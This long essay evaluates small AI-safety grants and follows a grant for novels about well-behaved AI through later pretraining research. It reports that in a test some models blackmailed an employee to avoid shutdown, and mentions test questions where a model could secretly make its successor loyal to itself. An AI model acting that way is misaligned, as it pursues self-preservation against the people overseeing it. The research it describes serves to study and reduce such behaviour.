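Sempere covered 23 of the more than 820 grants the LTFF eventually made, or about 3%. No comparable check of the rest has appeared. The fund commissioned some retrospective work but was unhappy with the results.

In 2024 an outsider curious about the missing outcomes looked through the fund's database. The resulting *Review of Past Grants* is mainly about $100,000 that Lone Pine Games received in July 2022 for a video game meant to explain the stop-button problem, the difficulty of building an AI system that will let people switch it off. The fund manager who had evaluated the grant replied in the comments that the outcomes of such projects vary enormously, and that the creator didn't seem to have done very much with the money. The manager would probably not make the grant again, partly because it had produced so little of quality and partly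 because money was scarcer by then. In mid-2022, before FTX collapsed, good projects were harder to find than funding.

This grant was twice the limit for a cheap bet, and the reviewer picked it because it looked bad, so it is not representative of the LTFF's grants. But it shows how little a donor could learn without asking a manager directly.

Privacy makes outside checks harder. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report that the fund paid out 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, and that 52 recipients, whose grants totaled $1.41 million, asked for no public report at all. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues report in *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations* that another 13 recipients made the same request in the next 11 months and 25 asked to stay anonymous. Some of these people had good reasons, but outsiders can't tell whether private projects did much better or worse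 than public ones.

The closing announcement from EA Funds included no figures on outcomes. In it, the LTFF's head, Caleb Parikh, wrote that the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, which was one reason not to hand its name to a new team. If he is right, donors would learn more from even a thorough review of the LTFF about its former managers than about the fund they can give to today.

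The LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has promised quarterly reports that assess its impact, with the first due before the end of 2026. EA Funds has asked donors to judge the fund by those reports. Giving What We Can, which evaluates funds for donors, decided that its earlier evaluation of the LTFF could not carry over to the new fund, which it plans to assess in early 2027. In 2026 it approached eight possible evaluators of work on catastrophic risks and found only one ready for assessment, a fund for nuclear weapons policy.

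### Manifund's favourites

Manifund has published more about its best grants than the LTFF has. Its 2026 appeal to donors lists the successes in this table, all from 2023 and 2024.

| Recipient | Amount | First money? | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | $2,500 | Yes | Tools for studying the inside of AI models |
| Robert Long | $7,200 | Came a year before Long founded Eleos AI | More than $2 million raised by Eleos |
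| Joseph Bloom | $25,000 | Not stated | Widely used research software; a senior job at UK AISI |
| ChinaTalk | $38,000 | First outside money | Growth from a part-time project to five full-time staff |
| Timaeus | $143,000 | Yes | Merger into Resolution |
| WMDP benchmark | $190,000 | Not stated | A standard test in its subfield |
| Apollo Research | $335,000 | No | Growth from eight people to about 40 |

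Some of these successes are connected. Bloom spent the grant on SAE Lens, a software library for analyzing what happens inside a model, and worked with Google DeepMind on Gemma Scope, which applies similar methods to DeepMind's own models. Bloom and Neuronpedia then built tools together. The two small grants from July 2023 therefore helped produce one body of work, and counting them as two independent successes would overstate how often the regrantors were right.

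The newsletter ChinaTalk is the best argument for small grants. Its founder, Jordan Schneider, had been running it part-time on about $35,000 a year. The regrantors gave him roughly another year's budget, so he could do less paid consulting. ChinaTalk covered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek well before most Western media noticed it. Richardson's *What makes a good "regrant"?* quotes the regrantor Joel Becker on why nobody else had paid. Philanthropists avoided China because they lacked expertise and feared the politics, and advertisers could be nervous for similar reasons. Becker's explanation is better evidence of counterfactual impact than the subscriber numbers.

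The results of the largest grants are harder to credit to Manifund. Apollo, which tests AI systems for scheming (secretly pursuing goals of their own), had already raised $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Manifund admits that this makes the grant less exciting, but still estimates a tenfold return, based on a guess that Apollo raised about $20 million from investors in 2026. This estimate has the same weakness as Manifund's $7.6 million valuation of its stake in Timaeus, since both use money raised to measure good done.

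A doctoral student and an undergraduate used a $190,000 grant to pay consultants to write the WMDP benchmark, a set of about 3,600 questions that measure a model's knowledge of how to make weapons of mass destruction and carry out cyberattacks. Researchers who try to remove dangerous knowledge from models now use it as a standard test.

### The grants Manifund liked less

In a 2025 post, Richardson also named three grants as poor fits for regranting. Richardson had only recently joined Manifund and called the whole post low-confidence "hot takes", but few funders in the field have published even that much criticism of their own grants.

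The regrantor Leopold Aschenbrenner gave Epoch AI $200,000 to pilot a new test of advanced AI models. The proposal was confidential, so other funders could not learn from it, and Epoch already had large supporters. Richardson also worried that AI companies could use a good test to train more capable models sooner.

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, gave $250,000 to one of the center's own projects, a platform for articles about AI. Richardson liked the articles but saw little point in the arrangement, because donors who wanted to support Hendrycks's own work could give to the center directly, and the grant didn't help those who wanted him to find other people's projects.

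The third grant was $100,000 from Adam Gleave to SaferAI, a French group that rates how well AI companies manage risk. Richardson feared that SaferAI was growing faster than its fairly inexperienced leaders could handle. Gleave still supported the grant, partly because few other AI policy groups had made any progress in the European Union and partly because SaferAI could not take Open Philanthropy's money.

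Austin Chen of Manifund noted that these were not necessarily bad grants. They were large, went to organisations that already had money, and came from single, very busy regrantors, so they did little that other funders could not have done. None of the three is therefore a failure in Sempere's sense. Neither of Manifund's reviews describes a microgrant that produced no results, although a program of speculative bets should have had dozens.

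Hendrycks disputed the criticism and said the WMDP grant would be a better example because it was similar and older. A year later, Manifund listed WMDP among its successes. The article platform had been running for only two weeks when Richardson assessed it, and a later review could well be more favorable.

### Seven hits out of how many?

Manifund lists 331 grants worth $5.1 million since 2023. It counts each regrantor's contribution separately, so the first Timaeus grant appears as four. Its count of 201 projects avoids this duplication. The seven recipients in the table are 3.5% of those projects and received about $741,000, or 15% of the money.

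The four that got $50,000 or less received $73,000 in total, a tenth of what all seven received. Only Neuronpedia and Long received microgrants. Those two outcomes are a very good result for less than $10,000, if the grants made the difference. But most of the grants in the 2025 cycle were also microgrants, and Manifund does not report what became of them.

The 3.5% figure is not a hit rate, because Manifund picked examples to show donors and did not rate the other 194 projects, some of which may also have been good. The 2025 grants are also too recent to judge by the same standard. The list of grants does not show which ones were a project's first funding, so donors can't check Manifund's claim that regrants are valuable because they come early.

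### ACX Grants after one year and after three

Scott Alexander has tried to follow up on all of his grants, including the disappointing ones. In late 2022 he asked the first 40 recipients to describe their progress and rate it from 1 to 10, where 5 meant "about as well as expected". The average rating was 6.5, according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Project Updates*. Of the 33 projects with a published score, 28 gave themselves at least a 5.

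Alexander thought the average might be so high because the recipients had been too modest when they applied, were exaggerating now, or had been lucky. Luck did play a part, because FTX's charitable fund started giving out large sums just after he made his grants, and several recipients got some of that money. He thought drawing attention to those projects might have been his program's most important result, since it moved more money than he did.

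The scores predicted little about how the projects later turned out. One team gave itself 10 out of 10 for software to check drug trial designs, but by 2025 it had abandoned the software, moved into AI safety and worked for a time with Anthropic. Another team gave itself a 5 for a tutoring system that language models soon made obsolete, but some of its work led to a venture-backed startup. Nils Krauss scored 1 because he had not begun his study of the brain, and he later returned the money.

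Alexander surveyed his grant recipients again in 2025 and included the 33 from his second round. By a count of the entries in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, 17 of the 73 projects had sent no update, though some had answered in 2022 and he found news of others online. The 42 grants made in 2025, including the $5,000 for novels about well-behaved AI, came too late for either survey.

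Most of the 73 had nothing to do with AI. Six were about AI safety from the start:

- A graduate student needed money to travel to job interviews, and is now a professor leading AI safety research.
- Luca De Leo wanted to get started in AI safety research, and now runs the AI safety group at the University of Buenos Aires.
- The Tarbell Fellowship trains journalists to cover AI. It finished its first class of seven, but Alexander could not find the particular program he remembered funding.
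- Good Ancestors, a lobbying group, gave evidence on AI safety to the Australian Senate alongside Google, Microsoft and Facebook.
- A workshop on a theoretical approach to AI safety took place as planned.
- Apart Research, which helps newcomers do their first research, was still running but urgently needed money. Manifund's regrantors gave it $115,000 that June.

None of these grants is an obvious failure, so the group looks much better than the LTFF's grants did in Sempere's review. But the standard here is lower, because holding a workshop or getting a job counts as a good result, whatever came of it afterwards. De Leo wrote in 2022 that applying was probably "the most pivotal thing I'll ever do", which is credible for someone who started far from the field's main centres. The future professor, by contrast, was already a strong candidate and might have paid for the interviews without the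 grant.

Good Ancestors is the only project for which Alexander claimed a large effect on policy. It grew out of a grant in his first round for lobbying on pandemics and other extreme risks. He credited it with getting the Australian government to sign an international declaration on AI safety and to work with organisations in the field, and thought this alone went a substantial way towards justifying the roughly $3 million that both rounds had cost. He also gave reasons for doubt, saying that lobbyists are good at sounding successful and politicians at making visitors feel heard. Some other funders had told him they feared that one apparently excellent lobbying group was doing harm by taking attention away from better ones.

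Grants for other subjects also ended up helping AI safety. One grantee, who ran unsuccessfully for political office, now works at an AI policy think tank. A $20,000 grant to Manifold, the prediction-market company, helped launch the people who later created Manifund, which has since distributed $5.1 million. The Manifold grant may be the most consequential cheap bet for AI safety, though nobody made it for that reason. Manifund now helps to run ACX Grants, so Alexander was also praising a partner.

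### Did ACX Grants earn back its cost?

Alexander tried to estimate the value of the whole program. The startups that had received his grants were together worth about $50 million. An investor who backs a company that early usually ends up with about 5% of it, which would be $2.5 million. About a fifth of his grants had gone to such startups, so if the charitable projects did equally well, they were worth another $10 million. The total is about four times what he spent.

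He called this a sanity check, and it is too weak to be much more than that. Much of the $50 million came from a single company, the valuations were old, and there is no particular reason to expect charities to do as well as startups. The check also covers every field he funded, so it provides almost no evidence about AI safety.

His other conclusions are discouraging for a funder of strange projects. He had hoped to do well by backing small, scrappy teams, but people with impressive credentials usually did better. When he had liked an idea but couldn't see how it would eventually do good, his doubt was almost always right, and he wished he had taken it more seriously. This is the most direct evidence so far on grants with an unclear mechanism, though he allowed that some of these projects might have done good in ways that are hard to measure.

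Sempere and Alexander agree that people with a track record did better. Part of the pattern may come from how the two assessed grants, since established people leave more public traces and write better updates. Established people may also need the money less. Alexander's example was Innovate Animal Ag, an animal welfare group whose founder came from Yale and Google. It did very well, but it already had money from Open Philanthropy, and he wondered how much difference his grant had made.

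### BlueDot and OpenAI

BlueDot Impact has made far more small grants than anyone else but has published the least about their results. After the first 77 grants, it announced in *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* that the program had worked and would expand. It didn't say how many projects were finished or what it meant by "worked". It said some of the most valuable grants were for things other than computing time, the program's usual purpose, so it widened the program's scope.

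About 94% of the Rapid Grants made by late November 2026 came after that announcement. Because the later grants were larger and had looser conditions, even excellent results from the first 77 would be weak evidence about the rest. BlueDot Impact's *Grants* also lists two newer kinds of larger grant: 19 for new projects and organisations, totalling $1.5 million, and 11 for journalists and other creators, totalling $803,000.

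BlueDot could produce the best record of grant outcomes in the field. It should already have completion reports from hundreds of recipients. Spending an hour on each of 100 randomly chosen grants, at $100 an hour, would cost $10,000, or about 0.2% of the $4.3 million awarded. This would be enough to estimate, to within about ten percentage points, the share of projects that delivered. With 1,362 grants, BlueDot could also begin to look for rare hits. If one in 100 grants is a hit, it should eventually have about 14.

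OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants were larger than their name suggests, starting at $100,000. OpenAI announced the $10 million program in December 2023 to fund research on how to control AI systems more capable than people. Neuronpedia received money from the program after Manifund had given it an initial $2,500. OpenAI was backing a project that other people had already tested, so Neuronpedia's success is better evidence for Manifund's grant than for OpenAI's.

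### Can these records be compared?

| Record | Who judged | Number | Outcome known | Called successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF grants, 2018–2019 | Sempere, from public information | 28 grants | 17 (61%) | 11 (39% of all, 65% of those known) |
| ACX Grants after one year, all fields | The recipients | 40 grants | 33 with a published score (83%) | 28 (70% of all, 85% of those scored) |
| ACX Grants after one to three years, AI safety only | The recipients and Alexander | 6 grants | 6 | Not rated |
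| Manifund, 2023–2026 | Manifund's staff | 201 projects | 11 discussed in the two reviews (5%) | 8 (4% of all) |
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | BlueDot | 1,362 grants | None published | "Worked", after 77 grants |

These figures were measured differently, so they don't show that Alexander chose better than the LTFF, or that Manifund did worse than both. Alexander's 85% comes from grant recipients rating themselves after one year. The LTFF's 39% comes from an outsider who counted a project as a success only if it had visible results after at least two years. Manifund's 4% is the share of projects it chose to praise. If the LTFF's recipients had rated themselves, its figure would probably be much higher.

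A success rate also leaves out how large the successes were. The hypothetical portfolio above returned about twice its cost, although 90 of its 100 grants achieved nothing. If 48 of another program's 100 grants did good worth exactly what they cost and the rest did none, that program would return less than half its cost, yet it would look far better under Sempere's categories.

There is no comparable record for large grants. Coefficient Giving publishes wins and disappointments that it selected itself. The organisations it funds also have staff to write reports, while a student with $2,000 may leave only a file on a laptop. Larger grants also tend to go to groups that have already succeeded with smaller ones, as happened with Timaeus and Neuronpedia. In a simple comparison, the later funder would get credit for a choice that the earlier one had made easier.

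In a fair test, the same reviewers would judge random samples of small and large grants of the same age without knowing who funded them. Reliably distinguishing a 40% success rate from a 50% one would require about 390 grants in each group. Among the small-grant programs, only the LTFF and BlueDot have made that many. Comparing value per dollar would be harder, because the reviewers would have to agree on what a successful AI safety project is worth.

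## What happened to a $5,000 grant for stories about well-behaved AI?

In 2025 Astral Codex Ten's program, ACX Grants, gave Aaron Silverbook $5,000 to generate about 5,000 novels in which AI behaves well. Researchers have since tested this grant more directly than almost any other in AI safety, by training AI models on the resulting text.

Language models first learn to predict huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet. That text includes many stories in which AI turns against people. When developers then tell a model that it is an AI, it may act like the AIs in those stories. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, or *hyperstition*, a word for ideas that come true because people spread them. If stories can influence models this way, stories about well-behaved AI might make them behave better.

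### The proposal and the funder's doubts

In his application, *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, Silverbook guessed that a training set holds about a trillion words, of which at most 10 billion are science fiction and perhaps 1 billion are fiction about AI. If AI misbehaves in 70% of the AI fiction, there are 700 million words of bad-AI fiction and 300 million of good-AI fiction. Generating a 100,000-word novel cost him a few dollars, so he could double the good-AI fiction with 3,000 novels for about $7,000.

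None of these figures came from a measurement. Doubling the amount of friendly-AI fiction also sounds more impressive than it is, since it would raise that fiction's share of the training set from 0.03% to 0.06%. Silverbook thought any plan for safe AI that relied on a nice internet was doomed, but he wanted to improve the odds slightly. He asked for about $5,000 to build a website and generate several thousand books, and hoped readers would later pay two dollars each to generate their own.

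He also wrote, "I'll just probably pay for it myself and do it anyway." This was honest, but it gave the funder good reason to doubt that the project needed the grant.

Scott Alexander had already argued in public that the idea was probably wrong. He belonged to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that had published a scenario in which AI escapes human control, and critics told the group that such writing could cause the disaster it described. The group replied in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, arguing that one more story on the internet would have a negligible effect and that a model's character depends mostly on *post-training*, the later stage in which developers reward good answers and successful problem-solving. In an Anthropic experiment, fake documents about Claude cheating on tasks made the model cheat more, but ordinary post-training removed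 most of the effect.

The group added that self-fulfilling misalignment would be good news if it were real, since developers could simply give an AI a million stories about AIs behaving well. Alexander thought he was joking. When he announced Silverbook's grant, he said it was for producing the novels "on the off chance that this helps". He also said that nobody had yet worked out how to get them into training data.

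### Five thousand novels and a new kind of angel

For the grant to make AI safer by the route in the proposal, five things have to happen:

- Silverbook publishes the novels.
- AI companies collect them for training.
- The companies' filters don't remove them.
- The novels make a model behave better.
- The improvement survives post-training.

The grant paid only for producing the text. Testing whether the text changes a model's behaviour requires a research group with far more computing power. Such a group can add the novels directly to a model's training data, so the test doesn't depend on whether a company would ever collect them.

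Aaron Silverbook delivered the novels. Most AI models were bad at ending a story, so he gave them existing plots to follow. In one novel, Huckleberry Finn travels with a helpful AI companion that doesn't turn evil. About 2,000 of the plot outlines were AI summaries of popular out-of-copyright books, and the other 3,000 came from a collection of plot summaries. Alexander's readers sent in about 200 ideas, but most had too little structure for the models to use.

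The full set contains about 881 million *tokens* (the words and pieces of words that a model reads), or roughly 660 million words. If Silverbook's guess about existing fiction was right, he more than tripled the amount of friendly-AI fiction online. At the price in his proposal, 5,000 novels would have cost about $11,700, so the grant probably covered less than half of that. He later called it a useful drop in the bucket.

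He then produced a second set of stories to test an idea from Alex Turner, the former Long-Term Future Fund grantee, and a colleague. Because AI already has a bad reputation in fiction, these stories would feature an invented kind of angelic being that always helps people. Researchers would train a model on the stories and then tell the model it was one of these beings. Silverbook wrote beforehand that he didn't really expect this to work, but it was cheap enough to try.

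The second set had about 40,000 stories of around 10,000 words each, in settings from ancient Egypt to the Great Depression. Each story illustrated three principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. Some principles were awkward to turn into fiction because they suggested cartoonish villains. Silverbook asked for stories about opposing racism, where the obvious villain was a very racist man, and about preventing human extinction, where it was someone like Doctor Apocalypse.

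### What happened when researchers used the stories

Geodesic Research, a group in Cambridge, England, tested both sets as part of a larger study, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026). The group trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. The leading models are far larger. Each model in the study was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of better material in a stage called *midtraining*.

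The main experiment compared four models. The researchers trained one on ordinary text and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus new documents about AIs in dangerous situations. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. These documents made up about 1% of the total training text.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with a safe choice and a tempting misaligned one. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The researchers had written thousands of the added documents to match each of 2,671 questions, and none for the other 1,503.

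| What the model read | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text and documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text and documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 45% to 9% was on questions about situations the documents also covered, which could explain part of it. But the model improved almost as much on questions without matching documents, and some of the improvement lasted through post-training. When the researchers told the finished models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on those documents did slightly worse on tests of general ability.

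None of the documents in that experiment came from Silverbook. Tice and colleagues tested his stories too, and they report negative results for fiction in an appendix. They added each set of stories during midtraining to a model trained on the filtered text. The novels and the angel stories both did much worse than the researchers' own documents, which cut misaligned choices on the matched questions from 31% to 2% in models trained on that text.

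Silverbook described one result from the angel stories as mildly positive. When the researchers told the model that it was one of the invented beings, it made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model. The comparison is weak, though, because the angel model's training data also left out most of the usual text about AI, and filtering out that text had by itself cut misaligned choices from 45% to 31%. The stories may have contributed little or nothing to the improvement.

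Tice and colleagues suggest several reasons why the fiction did badly. Novels spend most of their words on plot, scenery and other characters, while the targeted documents are all about how an AI should act. The novels also rarely put the AI in the high-stakes situations that the questions describe, and a small model may not be able to apply a lesson from a scene on Huckleberry Finn's raft to a question about designing its successor. Silverbook became more pessimistic about fiction as an efficient way to shape an AI's character. He suspected his stories were too repetitive for people to enjoy but still not repetitive enough to train a model well, and proposed trying something closer to television for toddlers.

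### Anthropic's stories did better

In May 2026 Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) that stories had helped its own models. The researchers wanted to stop a failure that had appeared in earlier tests. In one test, an AI agent reads a company's emails and learns that an employee plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless the employee cancelled the shutdown.

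Kutasov and colleagues suspected that Claude's safety training had included too many ordinary conversations, and that in unfamiliar situations the model therefore fell back on what it had learned earlier, including how AIs behave in science fiction. They found that Claude misbehaved more in a similar test when the AI in the scenario had a different name, which fits this explanation.

They then generated stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution. Training on just 14 million tokens of these stories significantly reduced misbehaviour, even though the stories were not about blackmail. A much larger mixture of stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. That figure doesn't isolate the effect of the stories, but in another comparison, adding about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) to the other documents cut blackmail and similar behaviour by a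 further factor of 1.3 to 3.

Stories were less efficient than conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives careful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the tests.

Silverbook's novels contain about 29 times as many tokens as Anthropic's 12,000 stories, so quantity can't explain why Anthropic's worked better. Anthropic's stories narrated the AI's reasoning and feelings, and showed it setting boundaries and staying calm in difficult conversations. Kutasov and colleagues were unsure whether these details mattered, and thought any stories about kind, ethical AI might be enough. Geodesic's result is some evidence against that. But Anthropic also used larger models and different tests, and nobody appears to have tried both sets of stories on the same model.

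### The argument over what Anthropic had shown

Anthropic said on social media that it believed the blackmail originally came from internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. Simon Lermen objected in *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition* (2026) that the experiments did not show this. Claude might have learned blackmail from stories about people and, for example, been playing a disgruntled employee. The test also practically invited blackmail by mentioning an affair that had no other purpose in the plot. Or post-training might have given the model a weak drive to gain power. Training on many good stories could overwhelm any of these causes.

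Lermen also worried that blaming the internet shifts responsibility from AI companies to the people who criticise them. Even if frightening stories made AI dangerous, a company that trained a model on them and released it would still be at fault.

Others replied that Anthropic had presented relevant evidence, since good stories improved behaviour and more of them improved it further. They said this showed that the text used early in training clearly matters, but agreed it did not prove evil-AI fiction was to blame. Lermen accepted that early training affects behaviour but thought Anthropic had been much too confident about the cause.

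Lermen seems right about the cause, but a funder of friendly-AI novels doesn't need to settle that dispute, because the novels would be useful if they made models safer, whatever had made the models unsafe. Lermen's other doubt is more important for the grant. An AI much more intelligent than people could work out for itself that power is useful for almost any goal, and no number of pleasant novels would prevent that. Lermen thought adding positive stories might help a little at best.

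### Was the idea right?

The broad idea has held up better than Alexander expected. Training a model on text about AI before post-training can change how it behaves, and adding examples of good behavior helps more than removing examples of bad behavior. Geodesic Research reports that leading AI companies now use such methods, but that the methods are not a complete solution once a model has gone through full post-training.

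Two later studies support Alexander's doubts about whether the effect lasts. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported tests with the documents that Tice and colleagues had written. The effects of the documents about badly behaved AI tended to disappear after training in step-by-step reasoning. In more realistic conversations and tasks, a model that had read about well-behaved AI scored about the same as one that had read about badly behaved AI.

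The other study, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), shows that a small amount of conflicting training can make a model much less likely to follow principles it was taught. The researchers trained a model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who assign crews to ships according to a fair charter, even when a cheaper crew is available. They then gave it 8,192 practice cases in which the fair choice was also the cheapest. When the two choices later differed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. In a second version, the researchers changed 164 of the practice cases (2%) to favour the cheapest crew over the fair one. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, though it still endorsed the charter in conversation.

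Baines and colleagues ran most versions only once, and assigning ships' crews is very different from refusing to blackmail someone. Still, post-training at an AI company could easily include a few examples that reward success over good behaviour.

These results don't necessarily contradict Anthropic's. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their constitution documents lasted through further training, but that training was also meant to make the model less harmful. The benefits of good early training seem to last when later training has the same goal, but may not when the two conflict.

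### Did this project show it?

Silverbook's grant did not produce the fall from 45% to 9% reported in the paper by Tice and colleagues. The novels were among the alternatives that did worse. A donor who read only the paper's summary and acknowledgements could easily credit the grant with the result, because Tice and colleagues thank Silverbook and his team.

| Step | Evidence from Silverbook's stories | Evidence from other text |
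|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes the text | Both sets are free to download | Tice and colleagues published their documents too |
| AI companies collect it | No public evidence | Anthropic wrote its own |
| Filters don't remove it | Not tested | Not needed when a company adds text deliberately |
| Models behave better | Negative for the novels, unclear for the angel stories | Positive in Geodesic's small models and at Anthropic |
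| The improvement survives post-training | Not reported | Mixed |

The original plan to flood the internet looks even weaker than these tests suggest. Geodesic made the novels nearly 2% of the midtraining data and still got a poor result. In a training set of a trillion words, they would make up less than 0.1%. Silverbook put them online as a single compressed file, which software that gathers web pages might well ignore. And a company that filtered out discussion of AI, as Alexander's group suggested it could if the worry proved correct, might remove the friendly novels along with the frightening ones.

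The grant might still count as a success if it is measured against what the funder had hoped for, as in Sempere's review. Silverbook delivered about as many novels as promised and then a second set of stories, and an outside group used both. Few $5,000 grants have led to as clear a test of their central idea. A reviewer who counted outputs would rate the project highly, even though the best evidence suggests that the novels don't work.

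### Would the research have happened anyway?

The most important research would almost certainly have happened without the grant. Turner had already called for such experiments in March 2025, in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*. He wanted researchers to measure the effect in existing models, compare remedies on a small scale and then persuade an AI company to try the best ones. Tice and colleagues write that essays by Turner and three other writers inspired their study, and that it would not have existed without them.

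Shallow Review's *Hyperstition studies* estimates that the field had the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers, so a little extra help could have been valuable. Turner told the AI news site Transformer, in *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that the danger was still "pretty hypothetical", although he thought the mechanism was probably real. But the people most likely to run the experiments were already interested, since the review names Turner and Kyle O'Brien, one of the researchers behind Geodesic's study.

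The grant probably didn't influence Anthropic's work. The company wrote its own stories, and it has used the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* in every model released since Claude Opus 4.5. Tice and colleagues used Opus 4.5 to write their test questions, so the model must have been available before their results were.

The grant may have made more difference to Geodesic's tests of fiction. Without Silverbook's novels, the researchers would have had to get another large collection of friendly-AI stories or skip the comparison. But Silverbook had said he would probably pay for the novels himself. The grant may have let him produce more of them or start sooner, and Alexander's announcement may have helped researchers find him, though no one has published evidence of either.

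The test also depended on resources that the grant could not have bought. Each of Geodesic's full training runs used about 20,000 hours of advanced AI chip time. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, each run would cost $40,000, eight times the grant. The tests of fiction would have cost much less because Geodesic added the stories only at the end of training, but those tests still relied on models it had already trained with donated computing time.

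### What was the grant worth?

Suppose again that success would be worth $100 million, which makes the break-even probability 1 in 20,000. The table gives one set of guesses for 2025 and another that accounts for the later experiments. It leaves out the chance that companies will pick up the novels from the internet by accident, which now looks negligible.

| Step | Guess in 2025 | Guess now |
|---|---|---|
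| Researchers test the stories | 1 in 2 | Done |
| The stories make a small model behave better | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20, in some future test |
| They also work in the most capable models | 1 in 5 | 1 in 2 |
| An AI company uses them because of this project | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| This prevents $100 million worth of harm | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| Overall chance | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 80,000 |
| Expected value | $5,000 | $1,250 |

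Anthropic's success makes it more likely that some stories can help a capable model, but a company that can write its own stories has little reason to use Silverbook's.

A negative result also has value. If it has an even chance of saving other researchers $20,000 of wasted work, it is worth $10,000 on average. In 2025 the chance of getting such a result was 45%, so it added $4,500 to the grant's expected value. Now that the result exists, it adds the full $10,000. This brings the grant's total expected value to $9,500 as of 2025 and $11,250 as of now.

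Those totals assume that nothing would have happened without the grant. If there was a 1 in 4 chance that Silverbook needed the money, they fall to about $2,400 and $2,800, or roughly 50 cents of good per dollar. If he certainly needed it, the grant did about two dollars of good per dollar, still below a bar of three dollars. Even the two-dollar figure is generous, because it leaves out the other money and computing time the tests required.

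All of these guesses could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and shrinkage would pull them towards the value of similar grants. But in both columns, the clear weakness is uncertainty about how much the grant changed what Silverbook did. His remark about paying for the novels himself cuts the grant's estimated value by three-quarters, more than all the experiments changed it. Alexander could have asked him before the grant what he would do with $5,000 that he wouldn't do without it.

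Alexander could also have paid in stages. Anthropic's smallest reported set of stories was about as long as 83 of Silverbook's novels, which would have cost roughly $200 at Silverbook's proposed price. Alexander could have bought that many first and promised the rest once a research group had agreed to test them. A poor result from so few novels would have been less convincing than Geodesic's, but he would have learned early whether anyone with enough computing power was interested. He could also have asked those researchers what kind of text they wanted before paying for thousands of novels.

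## How do funders guard against harm, favouritism and weak leftovers?

Silverbook's novels probably did no harm beyond wasting $5,000 and some donated computing time. Other small grants could do damage far greater than their cost. Most public examples involve harm that funders feared but nobody later confirmed, partly because funders usually keep their reasons for rejecting a project private.

### How a small grant can do damage

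Money meant for safety can speed up dangerous capabilities. The LTFF turned down one application that was full of buzzwords and endorsed by people in the field, because its managers could not tell how the work differed from ordinary research on making AI more capable. Some applicants see the danger themselves. One researcher got $120,000 from the fund to find ways to use language models in safety research "without advancing capabilities".

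A project can also spread hazardous information. In *So You Want To Run A Microgrants Program* (2022), Scott Alexander recalled that in the first round of ACX Grants, one evaluator might like a proposal because it would let people do many things with viruses, and another would point out that those things included bioterrorism. On three proposals, one evaluator gave the highest possible rating and another gave the lowest. A funder can sometimes pay for or arrange a check on such risks. The LTFF spent $9,000 on a workshop partly to judge how hazardous a new line of alignment research might be. When it funded Tessa Alexanian's biosecurity summit, it also put her in touch with experienced people in that field.

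Reputational damage is harder to trace. The LTFF's head wrote in *Closing the LTFF* that some of the grants he was most excited about had created reputational risks for the fund's host charity and for effective altruism. A connection with effective altruism can also hurt a grantee's work. In 2022 the LTFF paid Solomon Sia to study how to improve American rules on prediction markets. The manager who had recommended the grant later thought that the connection had been slightly helpful for such work in 2022 but was a moderate liability by 2023. Sia still considered it an advantage.

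A weak project can take money, staff or attention from a better one. If other researchers had not been enthusiastic about Alex Turner's work in 2019, Oliver Habryka would have worried that the LTFF's grant to Turner might draw people away from more promising approaches.

Crowding out can happen inside an organisation too. The LTFF gave the AI company Conjecture $72,827 for a workshop to interest Japanese researchers in AI safety. Caleb Parikh, who evaluated the request, liked the workshop but had doubts about the company's leadership. He also suspected that Conjecture might have paid for the workshop anyway and would now spend its own money on something less useful. He therefore cut his estimate of the grant's cost-effectiveness by about three quarters. Some of the Japanese participants later considered starting a safety organisation, so the workshop may have been worth funding even at the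 lower estimate.

### When any one funder can say yes

When there are more funders, an unusual project has more chances of being funded, but so does a harmful one. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem the *unilateralist's curse* in 2016. If several well-meaning people can each act alone, the one who acts is likely to be the one who most overestimates the benefits.

Suppose ten funders each have a 10% chance of wrongly approving a harmful project. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten refuse is 0.9^10, or 35%, so the project has a 65% chance of being funded. Even if each funder had only a 1% chance of making this mistake, the project would still have a nearly 10% chance of being funded.

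Requiring more than one approval reduces the danger but also blocks good projects. The table compares the harmful project with a good long shot that each funder has a 30% chance of approving.

| Approvals needed from ten funders | Harmful project funded | Good long shot funded |
|---|---|---|
| One | 65% | 97% |
| Two | 26% | 85% |
| Three | 7% | 62% |
| All ten | Almost never | Almost never |

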